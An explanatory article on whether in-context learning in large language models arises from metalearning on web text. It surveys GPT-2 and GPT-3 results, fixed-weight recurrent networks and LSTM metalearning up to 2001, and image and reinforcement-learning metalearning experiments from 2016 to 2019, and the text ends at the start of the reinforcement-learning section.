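# Is in-context learning in large language models explained by metalearning on internet-scale text?

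## What are in-context learning and metalearning?

In-context learning happens when a model uses information in its input to get better at a task, while the model itself stays the same. The best-known examples come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can often learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Metalearning, or learning to learn, means training a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. One explanation of in-context learning in language models is that their ordinary training on text amounts to metalearning.

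An example from 2020 shows the ability at work. Take an English word, put a random punctuation mark or space between its letters, and write the damaged word, an equals sign and the repaired word on one line. After a number of such lines, write a damaged word and stop at the equals sign. Cut down to two lines, the prompt looks like this:

```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l =
```

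The model only has to continue the text, and the right continuation is "reciprocal". In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, the language model OpenAI built that year, on this task with 10,000 common words. GPT-3 repaired 8.3% of the words when given an instruction and no examples, 45.4% with one example, and about 67% with a hundred. They changed only the text before the blank between these tests and did not retrain the model. But on restoring words spelled backwards, GPT-3 stayed below 0.5% however many examples it received.

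### Weights, context and memory

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Nearly all of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are weights. During training, the network makes a prediction, a loss function measures how bad the prediction was, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, the developers freeze the weights, so a user's prompt doesn't change them.

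For a language model the prediction is always the next token, a piece of text that in GPT-3's case averages about 0.7 of a word. The model gives a whole text a probability by multiplying its predictions together:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The loss at position $i$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual token there. The context is all the tokens before that position. GPT-3's context could hold up to 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples of most tasks.

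Architectures differ in how they store the context. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and updates a state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, at every step. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) gives the simplest update as $s_t=\sigma(W^R s_{t-1}+W^I x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state, $\sigma$ is a squashing function, and $W^R$ and $W^I$ are the weight matrices. After training, the matrices stay fixed, so anything the network retains from earlier in the sequence must be stored in $s_t$.

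This plain version trains poorly because the training signal fades as it travels back through many steps. The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a memory cell with the update $c_t=r_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot z_t$. For each number in the cell, the gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old content stays, and the gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $z_t$ enters. State-space models such as Mamba keep nearly the same update but compute the gates only from recent inputs, not from the previous state, so a computer can process all the steps of a training sequence in parallel.

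A transformer, the architecture of GPT-3 and of most language models since, has no such bottleneck. Its attention layers store two vectors, a key and a value, for every position so far. The current position produces a third vector, the query. The layer compares the query with all the keys, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A transformer can therefore use the third example in a prompt directly, while an LSTM can use only what its state has kept of it. However, a transformer's memory use grows with the length of the text, and the amount of computation grows with the square of that length.

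### Telling it apart from ordinary learning, and measuring it

In-weights learning is the ordinary kind, in which training changes the weights. A network can get the right answer through either kind of learning, so an experimenter has to rule out one to measure the other. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) did this with sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth character for the network to label. To test in-context learning, they used two kinds of character that never appeared in training and assigned the labels 0 and 1 afresh for each sequence, so the weights could not contain the answer. Guessing between the two labels is right half the time. To test in-weights learning, they asked for the label of a character from the training set, which kept its old label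 and did not appear among the eight examples, so the context was no help. The chance of guessing correctly in this test is about 1 in 1,600.

Researchers measure in-context learning in language models in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy, the share of right answers as the number of examples in the prompt increases, as in the jump from 8% to 67% above. The other is the fall in loss along the context, because a model that uses earlier tokens should predict late tokens better than early ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines a score for this, the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th, where lower is better. With natural logarithms, a score of −0.4 would mean that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

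The loss measure needs no examples and works on any text, but it captures much more than task learning. Loss also falls because the model has already seen the characters' names or the author's habit of writing "colour" with a u. Some researchers count all of this as in-context learning. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) defines the ability as any metalearned use of earlier observations in a sequence to support later predictions, a range that starts at simple memory and has few-shot learning somewhere in the middle. This definition is defensible, but it means that falling loss alone doesn't show that a network can learn a new task from examples.

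Accuracy can also mislead. In LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with many. Brown and colleagues suggest that the examples helped by showing that the answer is exactly one word. GPT-3 could presumably complete such passages already, and it learned only the test's format from the prompt.

### Outer loop, inner loop and episode

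*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) defines a learning algorithm as a function that takes a set of examples and a new input, and whose predictions improve as the set grows. Gradient descent fits this definition. A network with frozen weights might also fit, if it receives the examples as part of its input. Metalearning is then a search for weights that make the network a learning algorithm.

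The search has two levels. In the outer loop, training slowly adjusts the network's weights over a great many tasks. In the inner loop, the trained network quickly learns one task, using whatever procedure the outer loop produced rather than a learning rule written by hand. Other kinds of metalearning use a hand-written rule in the inner loop. In MAML, for instance, that rule is gradient descent, which changes the weights for each task, so MAML is not in-context learning.

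*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) describes training a network to learn in context as ordinary supervised training on sequences. The network receives $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots, x_n$ and is trained to output $f(x_n)$, with the function $f$ varying from sequence to sequence.

An episode is one training sequence drawn from one task. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024) divides each episode into demonstrations $S^{\text{demo}}$, queries $X^{\text{query}}$ and target answers $Y^{\text{target}}$. The outer loop adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize $p_\theta(Y^{\text{target}}\mid S^{\text{demo}},X^{\text{query}})$ across many episodes.

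What the network learns depends on what changes between episodes. In one of their examples, the network has to translate made-up commands into symbols. If "jump" means B in one episode, "jump twice" is B B; if it means C in another, "jump twice" is C C. Had "jump" always meant B, the outer loop could have stored that fact in the weights, and the network could have scored well while ignoring the demonstrations. Because the meaning changes, the network has to read the demonstrations to score well. A model trained on sequences deliberately built this way is an explicitly metatrained model. GPT-3 is not one, because nobody arranged its training text into episodes.

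### Two formats for error feedback

To learn a task, a network needs both inputs and error feedback, which is information that lets it compare its predictions with the right answers. In practice, this feedback is nearly always the right answer itself, and the network has to work out the error. Irie and Gershman distinguish two ways to supply it. In the delayed format, the answer to each input arrives with the next input. In the synchronous format, each demonstration input arrives with its own answer, and a special marker replaces the answer when the network has to make a prediction.

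If the hidden rule of an episode is "double the number and add one", and the inputs are 1, 4, 2 and 6, the four steps run as follows.

| Step | Delayed: network receives | Delayed: it should predict | Synchronous: network receives | Synchronous: it should predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, no answer yet | 3 | 1 with answer 3 | nothing |
| 2 | 4, and the previous answer, 3 | 9 | 4 with answer 9 | nothing |
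| 3 | 2, and the previous answer, 9 | 5 | 2 with answer 5 | nothing |
| 4 | 6, and the previous answer, 5 | 13 | 6 with the marker | 13 |

By step 4, both networks have received the same three solved examples. The delayed format is harder because the network has to hold each input in memory until the answer arrives one step later. It also provides more training signal per sequence, since the network makes a prediction at every step and each one can be scored. The prediction at step 1 can only be a guess, but if the network has learned to learn, its errors should shrink over the following steps.

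### What the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers reported

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) presented GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained on about 8 million web pages. The pages were collected by following links that users of the forum site Reddit had rated well. Radford and colleagues proposed that web text contains many demonstrations of tasks, and that a large enough model would begin to infer and perform those tasks because doing so makes the text easier to predict. As evidence, they quoted sentences from the training set that happen to include translations between French and English, such as a remark that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum".

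They tested translation by filling the context with pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by an English sentence and an equals sign. On BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations, GPT-2 scored 5 into French, slightly worse than swapping words one by one with an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 into English, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. The team was surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all, because they had deliberately filtered out pages in other languages, and a later search found only 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. On factual questions, with example questions and answers in the context, GPT-2 got 4.1% right. The paper calls all of this "zero-shot", meaning that no weights changed, even when the prompt contained examples.

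GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger, and this time Brown and colleagues varied the number of examples. They ran each task zero-shot (an instruction only), one-shot (one example) and few-shot (usually 10 to 100 examples) on eight models from 125 million parameters upward. How much the examples helped depended heavily on the task. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot. On TriviaQA, also a set of factual questions, it rose only from 64.3% zero-shot to 71.2% few-shot. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, few-shot GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results tended to widen as models grew, which the team took as a hint that larger models are better metalearners.

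"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that made in-context learning famous, already explained it in terms of metalearning. In the paper's account, training on text is the outer loop, and what happens as the model reads a single prompt is the inner loop. "In-context learning" is its name for the inner loop. The paper cites as a precursor a 2001 paper by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, in which a recurrent network adapts through its changing activity while its weights stay fixed.

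Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt or recognises tasks it met in training. In a footnote, they describe their terms as "intended to remain agnostic" on this question, and in discussing limitations they describe a spectrum and suspect that the answer varies by task. They reason that the ability to translate must come from training, while unscrambling words and using invented ones look more like fresh learning. In one test with an invented word, GPT-3 was told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument and produced a sentence about getting one from an uncle and playing it at home. They thought the scrambling tasks were unlikely to occur in the training text but could not confirm it. Their automatic search was no use for the punctuation task because it ignored punctuation.

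People now use the term with much less of this caution. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, observes that practitioners often say "in-context learning" only when a model seems to be learning something new. *Nested Learning* (2025) argues that the term has also narrowed in a different way, because the original definition fit any language model but later formal versions described only transformers.

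### Three claims in one explanation

Irie and Gershman conclude that in-context learning in language models should not surprise anyone, and they say that describing it as a somewhat magical gift of large transformers is misleading. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, still calls it surprising and poorly understood, partly because the weights stay fixed and smaller models seemed to lack the ability. The argument that in-context learning is unsurprising contains three claims, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

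The claim about form is that next-token prediction poses the same kind of problem as an episode with delayed feedback, since each token the model tries to predict becomes its next input. We can check this from the definitions alone. But the form by itself tells us little, because a file of random, unrelated tokens has it too, and no network could learn a task from reading one.

The metalearning explanation therefore depends on ordinary text containing enough passages whose earlier part helps predict the later part, and on these passages being varied enough to serve as practice. This is an empirical claim, and Irie and Gershman say only that internet-scale text "could provide" what is needed.

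The claim about architecture is that any general-purpose sequence network, whether an LSTM or a transformer, would acquire the ability under such training. We can't test this claim from the history of language models. As Chan and colleagues point out, researchers noticed in-context learning just as transformers were replacing recurrent networks, and models were also growing enormously in those years.

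## How did networks with fixed weights learn new functions by 2001?

Thirty years before GPT-3, researchers showed that a network can learn without changing its weights, an ability they called fixed-weight learning. A recurrent network's weights hold a learning rule, and its internal signals hold what the rule has learned so far. Researchers first worked out such weights by hand. By 2001, ordinary training could find them, and an LSTM could learn a quadratic function from about 35 examples.

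The idea dates back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a founding paper on artificial neural networks. Its Theorem 7 reads, "Alterable synapses can be replaced by circles." A synapse here is a connection between two neurons, and a circle is a loop of connections that returns a signal to where it started. Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections* that the theorem proposes recurrence as a substitute for connections that change.

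In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that adjust weights. The theorem covers most of the networks and algorithms then in use. As a demonstration, they converted a network that learns by backpropagation, the standard way of computing how much each weight contributed to an error, into a fixed-weight network. In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics* (1991), they described the conversion as suitable for chips and optical hardware. They also thought it mattered for biology, since understanding a brain's networks might require measuring fixed parameters throughout them.

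### Converting one synapse

Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, explain the conversion on a single synapse. The synapse multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$ to give the output $y=wx$. After each example, a learning rule outside the network computes a new weight from the input, the output, the error $\delta$ and the old weight:

$$w_{\text{new}}=f(x,\,y,\,\delta,\,w_{\text{old}})$$

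Suppose the rule is $w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+0.5\,\delta x$, the weight starts at 0, and the right answer is $0.8x$. If the input is 1 every time, the network outputs 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, and so on, approaching 0.8.

The conversion starts by replacing the rule $f$ with a small network, which is possible because a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. Since $f$ needs the old weight as an input, the small network's output has to feed back into its input. The current value of $w$, say 0.4, now travels round that loop as a signal.

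The last part to replace is the synapse, which multiplied $x$ by a stored constant. Since $w$ is no longer constant, a unit that multiplies two incoming signals takes its place. (A few more standard neurons can approximate this unit.) Apart from some details of timing, the converted network does what the original did, and outputs 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 on the same examples. Its weights stay the same throughout. They encode the instruction "add half the error times the input" and would be no different if the right answer were $-0.3x$, because only the signal in the loop depends on the function.

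Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, designed four complete networks like this. Two had backpropagation built into their weights. The other two used a rule that needs less computation, also based on gradient descent, which the team found by trying variations in the wiring. All four learned both Boolean and continuous functions. Most weights could be slightly off without harm, but those on the storage loops had to be accurate to within 0.5%, because a stored signal passes through its loop at every step and errors compound. With a loop weight of 0.995 instead of 1, only 61% of the signal is left after 100 steps, and with 1.005 it has grown to 165%.

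### From design to training

Converting a network by hand requires a learning rule to put into it. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell removed this requirement. They argued that any recurrent network can be regarded as containing some learning rule, and that one with random weights is "simply a very inefficient learning machine." Its error changes continuously with its weights, so gradient descent on the weights should improve the rule. Many earlier attempts at metalearning with neural networks had relied on evolutionary search, which takes too much computation for large networks. The group described its experiments in two papers that year. The one with Hochreiter as first author is the precursor that the GPT-3 paper cites.

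Younger and colleagues trained their networks with the usual algorithms and changed only the data, so that the function changed from one stretch of examples to the next. This is probably the paper's most important point for the metalearning explanation of language models, because they state that the choice of training data is what separates metalearning from ordinary learning.

Their simplest family was the sixteen Boolean functions of two arguments, such as AND, OR and XOR, which take two values of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. The training data consisted of 100 picks from the sixteen, in random order, with 256 random examples for each pick. At every step the network received the two arguments and the correct answer to the *previous* step, which is the delayed format from the last section. The team chose to supply that answer rather than the previous error. Only the training program received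 the answer to the current step, which it used to measure the error.

The second family, the semi-linear functions, contains everything that a single neuron with two inputs can compute when its weights lie between −1 and 1:

$$y=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1+\tanh(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3)\bigr)$$

The third family contains the quadratic functions of two variables,

$$y=ax_1^2+bx_2^2+cx_1x_2+dx_1+ex_2+f$$

with all six coefficients between −1 and 1 and the result rescaled to lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

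They tried several recurrent architectures, and only the LSTM succeeded fully. It learned to learn all three families, though the quadratics needed a larger version with a second hidden layer. The test error in the table is the mean squared error on fresh data after training. The last column is the average number of steps the trained network took to learn a function.

| Functions | Hidden layers | Examples per function | Training epochs | Test error | Steps to learn |
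|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 6 memory cells and 6 ordinary neurons | 256 | 800 | 0.0058 | 10 |
| Semi-linear | same | 64 | 10,000 | 0.0008 | 10 |
| Semi-linear | same | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.0025 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 12 memory cells and 6 ordinary neurons, then 40 ordinary neurons | 100 | 25,000 | 0.00068 | 35 |

(For the quadratics, the paper's abstract says 30 steps rather than 35.) These experiments measure in-context learning by how the error falls along the sequence, much as a language model's loss falls along its context. The error jumped when a new Boolean function began and was low again within a few steps. The outer loop was far slower. An epoch is one pass through all the training data, here 25,600 examples, so the Boolean network went through about 20 million examples in training before it could learn a function from ten.

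In the two semi-linear rows, the network learned in 10 steps with 64 examples per function and in 50 steps with 1,000. One likely reason is that training minimised the error over the whole sequence. Ten bad steps out of 64 raise the average error much more than fifty out of 1,000, so training on longer sequences favours fast learning less. However, the network given 1,000 examples also trained for half as many epochs, which could explain some of the difference.

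The LSTM needed 35 steps to learn a quadratic, about six times the minimum number of examples. The function has six unknown coefficients and the answers contain no noise, so six well-chosen examples would determine it exactly, by solving six linear equations. The LSTM's test error of 0.00068 is harder to judge, because the paper gives no baseline for this family. If the rescaling maps the whole possible range of $y$, from −6 to 6, onto 0.2 to 0.8, then most targets lie close to 0.5. A network that always answered 0.5 would then have an error of about 0.0018, assuming uniformly random inputs and coefficients, which is less than three times the LSTM's. If the rescaling was different, the LSTM's result could be much more impressive.

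### Ten steps to learn XOR

XOR, one of the sixteen Boolean functions of two arguments, returns 1 when its arguments differ and 0 when they are equal. Suppose the hidden function has just changed to XOR and the network has noticed the change. The table below shows how a stream of random examples might begin. The fifth column counts how many of the sixteen functions agree with all the answers so far.

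| Step | Arguments | Answer to previous step | Correct output | Functions still possible | Can the network be sure of its output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | none for this function | 1 | 16 | no |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | no |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes, same pair as step 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | no |
| 5 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 6 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 7 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
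| 8 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 9 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

At step 3, the network has to connect the 1 that arrived at step 2 with the arguments it received at step 1, which are no longer in its input. From step 5 to step 8, two candidate functions remain, XOR and the function that returns 1 only for the pair 0, 1. They differ only on the pair 1, 0, so the network can't distinguish them until that pair appears.

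Random sampling therefore limits how fast anything can learn XOR from this stream. The first draw always gives a new pair. The second new pair takes 4/3 draws on average, the third takes 2 and the fourth takes 4, which adds up to 8.3 draws. The last answer arrives one step later. The LSTM needed about ten steps, so it learned nearly as fast as the examples allowed.

Its test error fits with this. The best possible guess the first time each of the four pairs appears is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. The total is then 1 per function, or 0.0039 averaged over 256 steps. Assuming the reported 0.0058 is an average over whole sequences, the network's total was about 1.5. Some of the extra error probably comes from the switch between functions, when the network would still have been answering according to the old one.

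### What the memory cells held

Younger and colleagues looked at the output of the memory cells to see what the networks stored. The Boolean network used four cells, each effectively on or off, as a binary code for the sixteen functions. Four such cells are exactly enough, since $2^4=16$. The network had learned from its training data that only sixteen functions were possible, and it used the examples to identify which one applied.

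Whether this counts as learning a new function is debatable. With 100 random draws from the sixteen Boolean functions, the training data almost certainly included all of them, even XOR, so at test time the network only had to identify a function it had already seen. The continuous families are better evidence. A test function with freshly drawn coefficients will almost never have appeared in training, and the network has to estimate numbers instead of choosing from a list. The semi-linear network stored three continuous values, which matches the three weights that define a function in that family. In both cases, however, the weights already encoded the general form of the function, and the network only needed the examples to determine what varied.

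The quadratic network also stored continuous values and produced a signal roughly proportional to one divided by the step number. Younger and colleagues believe that the network used this signal to give more influence to errors near the start of a sequence, which speeds up learning. A running average works in a similar way. The second number moves the average 1/2 of the way towards itself, the third moves it 1/3 of the way, and the hundredth moves it 1/100 of the way. Early examples should change the estimate more because it is still poor. People who train networks often shrink the learning rate over time for the same reason. The quadratic network learned to produce its signal through gradient descent, without anyone programming it in.

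Younger and colleagues believe the other recurrent networks fell short because they lacked two necessary features of the LSTM. The first is a storage loop with a weight of exactly 1 and no squashing function. A plain recurrent network squashes its state at every step, so even with a loop weight of 1 and no new input, a stored 0.8 would shrink to 0.66, then 0.58, then 0.52. The LSTM of 2001 fixed the loop weight at 1 by design (the gate $r_t$ in the formula given earlier was added later), which avoided the 0.5% tolerance that had made the hand-designed networks so delicate. The second feature is the input gate. A new example arrives at every step and would disturb the stored value if there were no gate, so the network has to learn when to shut new information out.

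Younger's team had included the LSTM because a colleague, Yashwant Shitoot, noticed how much it resembled the hand-designed fixed-weight networks. The team's hypothesis that any recurrent network is a potential metalearner is similar to the claim that any general-purpose sequence network will learn in context with the right training, so their results bear on that claim. The LSTM's success showed that attention isn't necessary, at least for tasks this small. But their other networks didn't fully succeed with the same data, so a network had to hold on to information over many steps as well as be able to learn in principle.

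### Fast weights, self-modifying networks and the question of credit

Others were working on learning to learn by different routes in the same years, and who came first depends on what you count. Irie and Gershman credit Cotter, Conwell and Younger with fixed-weight learning, and describe the 2001 LSTM work as in-context regression that predates the term. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who invented the LSTM with Hochreiter, starts earlier. His 2020 account, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, begins with his own diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987). The thesis applied genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by variation and selection, to itself in order to breed better ways of breeding programs. It therefore had an outer and an inner level of learning, but it was very different from a network that learns from examples in its input.

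Schmidhuber's next proposal, *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991), came closer. It describes two networks without recurrent connections. The slow network learns by gradient descent. Its outputs change the weights of the fast network at every step, so those weights act as short-term memory. Schmidhuber thus replaced loops with changing weights, the reverse of what McCulloch and Pitts had done. One advantage is storage space, because a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights that can hold information. The simplest modern version of this design is mathematically equivalent to a transformer with simplified attention.

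The 1991 experiments tested memory, not the learning of new functions. In one, the system had to remember which of three parking slots a driver had left a car in while irrelevant inputs kept arriving. It solved the task within 6,000 steps. Schmidhuber claims his was the first system to learn by gradient descent to control fast weights, and he credits Christoph von der Malsburg with stressing the importance of rapidly changing connections in 1981. Irie and Gershman give the same account, but Irie used to work with Schmidhuber, so their account isn't quite independent confirmation.

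Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) describes a network with special inputs for receiving its own errors and reading its own weights, and special outputs for changing those weights, including the ones that control the changes. In principle, it could improve the way it learns, then improve the way it improves, and so on. Schmidhuber called the paper, which reports no experiments, a thought experiment. He acknowledged that the algorithm needed a lot of computation and was likely to get stuck in poor solutions. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) found that few if any practical studies had followed.

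Schmidhuber reserves the phrase "true metalearning" for systems whose learning algorithm can modify its own code. A strict reading of that definition seems to exclude a network whose weights never change, yet his history includes Hochreiter's 2001 LSTM.

Bengio and colleagues took another approach, starting in 1990. *Learning a synaptic learning rule* treats the rule for changing a synapse as a function with a few adjustable parameters. Many neurons share this function, which uses only information available at the synapse. Gradient descent or a genetic algorithm finds good parameters. As with MAML, the inner loop changes weights, so this isn't in-context learning.

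In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) credit all these researchers. They call Schmidhuber's self-modifying networks perhaps the most general approach, and say that the 2001 papers connected the earlier lines of research by feeding the output of backpropagation in one network into a second network that learns. That fairly describes Andrychowicz and colleagues' own method, in which an LSTM receives gradients and proposes weight changes for another network, but not the experiments of Younger and colleagues, in which a single network received the previous answer and no gradients.

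Schmidhuber also co-wrote *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023), which gives the fixed-weight papers due credit. It lists the papers of 1990, 1991, 1999 and 2001 as the seminal works on learning from a sequence of examples, and says that the idea was later "rebranded" as in-context learning. The term fits both the 2001 LSTM and GPT-3, since both learn with frozen weights, but using one name for both obscures how differently they acquired this ability.

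### One family of functions at a time

Younger and colleagues made each training sequence a learning problem, and they trained each network on a single family of functions. They used separate networks for Boolean functions and quadratics, and they report no test of a network on a family it had not been trained on. All the data were synthetic. Every function had two inputs and one output, the answers contained no noise, and the test functions came from the same range as the training functions. Researchers moved on to images only in the following decade.

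A learning rule that fits one family of problems can be fast because it assumes so much about them, and it may fail when those assumptions are wrong. Younger and colleagues cite a 2000 evolutionary study by Runarsson and Jonsson, which concluded that evolved rules learn quickly but are tuned to the class of problems they evolved on. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran into this limit with an LSTM they trained to adjust the weights of a small image classifier with 20 hidden units. The LSTM still worked well when they doubled the units or added a layer, but it stopped working when they replaced the classifier's squashing function with a different nonlinearity.

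The input format also made learning easier for the 2001 networks. The previous answer always arrived one step late, through an input used for nothing else. Web text has no such input. An answer may come a line after the question, three pages later, or not at all, and a language model receives it as tokens like any others.

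## What did the image and reinforcement-learning experiments of 2016 to 2019 add?

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers extended the method of the 2001 experiments from small mathematical functions to images, slot machines, mazes and a robot hand. Networks with frozen weights learned to name characters they had never seen and to find the best of fifty slot machines. The experiments also showed that architecture can matter a great deal. Plain recurrent networks learned well from rewards but had serious trouble learning new classes of images.

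### Naming unfamiliar characters

*One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues, 2016) trained a network on 1,200 characters from Omniglot, a collection of more than 1,600 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each, and tested it on the rest. In the basic version, each episode had 50 drawings of five characters in random order. The network had to give each drawing one of five labels, and it received the right labels in the delayed format.

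Every episode used a new selection of characters and reassigned the labels. As with the changing meanings of "jump" in Irie and Lake's example, this prevents the network from storing the answers in its weights. Over many episodes each character has every label equally often, so a network that uses only the current drawing can do no better than give each label a probability of 1/5, for an average loss of ln 5, or about 1.61. To get below that, the network has to find an earlier drawing of the same character in the episode and use the label that followed it. The weights can still store whatever stays constant across episodes, such as how to tell that two drawings show the same character.

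After 100,000 training episodes, the team froze the weights and tested the networks on the held-out characters. The table gives few-shot percent accuracy by how many times the character had appeared in the episode.

| | 1st time | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without memory | 24.4 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| LSTM | 24.4 | 49.5 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| People | 34.5 | 57.3 | 70.1 | 81.4 | 92.4 |
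| Memory-augmented network | 36.4 | 82.8 | 91.0 | 94.9 | 98.1 |

The network without memory stayed near 20% accuracy, which confirms that the weights alone could not supply the answers. The LSTM learned in context, since its accuracy doubled after a single example, but it stopped improving at about 63%.

The memory-augmented network is an LSTM with access to a table of 128 rows, each holding 40 numbers. It reads from the table almost as a transformer's attention layer reads from earlier positions, except that the table has a fixed size. It writes to either the least recently used row or the row it has just read. It can therefore store a new character without disturbing the others, which is hard for an LSTM that keeps everything in one state.

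Pure guessing should give 20% accuracy on a character's first appearance, but people and the memory-augmented network both did better. Some participants said they gave an unfamiliar character a label they had not yet seen used. If each character has its own label, someone who did this perfectly would be right 1/5 of the time on the first character, 1/4 on the second, and so on up to every time on the fifth, for an average of 46%. The LSTM's score of 24.4% doesn't show that it used this strategy, because the network without memory scored the same. A network would get 24% on first appearances just by not repeating the label it had last received.

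The comparison with people is informal. Nine participants completed two scored episodes each, so every percentage in their row is based on at most 90 answers. They had no time limit but couldn't take notes or look back at earlier drawings. The team also tried testing people on fifteen characters per episode, but gave up because the task was too difficult and demotivating.

Santoro and colleagues then made the labels harder by using random strings of five letters, such as "ecdba". There are 3,125 possible strings, so a random guess would almost never be right. With fifteen characters per episode, the memory-augmented network labeled 62.6% of characters correctly on their second appearance and 95.3% on their tenth, compared with 2.2% and 12.7% for the LSTM.

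The team normally emptied the memory table between episodes. When they left the old contents in place, training with five characters per episode was much slower because outdated labels interfered with the new ones. But with ten characters per episode, the network eventually did about as well as it had with an emptied table, and the team could not say why.

### Adding attention

Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017), in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, thought that recurrent networks do badly because all information about the past must pass through the state one step at a time. Their network, SNAIL, has no recurrence and instead alternates attention layers with temporal convolutions, which combine the current position with positions a fixed number of steps back. They gave it the examples in the synchronous format.

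They also used mini-ImageNet, which contains colour photographs of 100 kinds of object. It is harder than Omniglot because two photographs of a dog can have much less in common than two drawings of the same letter. The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the full network and of versions with parts removed or replaced, with five classes per episode and one or five examples of each class.

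| Network | Omniglot, 1 example | Omniglot, 5 examples | mini-ImageNet, 1 example | mini-ImageNet, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with several layers | 78.1 | 90.8 | training failed | training failed |
| Convolutions only | 98.8 | 99.2 | 55.1 | 61.2 |
| Attention only | same as SNAIL | same as SNAIL | 49.9 | 63.9 |
| SNAIL (both) | 99.1 | 99.8 | 55.7 | 68.9 |

An LSTM got 78.1% after one example in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, against 49.5% in the 2016 experiment by Santoro and colleagues. Mishra and colleagues first used a separate convolutional network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, and their LSTM didn't have to hold a drawing in memory until the label arrived. Some of the LSTM's poor performance in 2016 was therefore probably due to the set-up rather than to recurrence.

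On these Omniglot tests, the version of SNAIL with only convolutions almost matched the full model. Convolutions and attention both give direct access to earlier positions, and either one was enough for episodes with five characters. With twenty characters per episode, the team could not train the version with only convolutions.

They also tested whether the procedure SNAIL had learned for matching new images to labelled examples would work on other kinds of image. They took a SNAIL trained on Omniglot's handwritten characters, froze everything except the part that processes images, and retrained that part on photographs. The procedure carried over well enough for this SNAIL to score 50.6% on mini-ImageNet with one example per class, only about five points below a SNAIL trained on photographs from the start.

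### Rewards as feedback

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and receives rewards. A reward is weaker feedback than a label because it covers only the action the agent took, without identifying the right one. The agent therefore has to explore, which means trying actions whose rewards it doesn't know yet.

Two groups independently extended the 2001 method to this setting in November 2016. In the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a recurrent network on many related tasks. At every step, the network receives its last action and the reward that followed. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network has to infer from these inputs which actions lead to reward.

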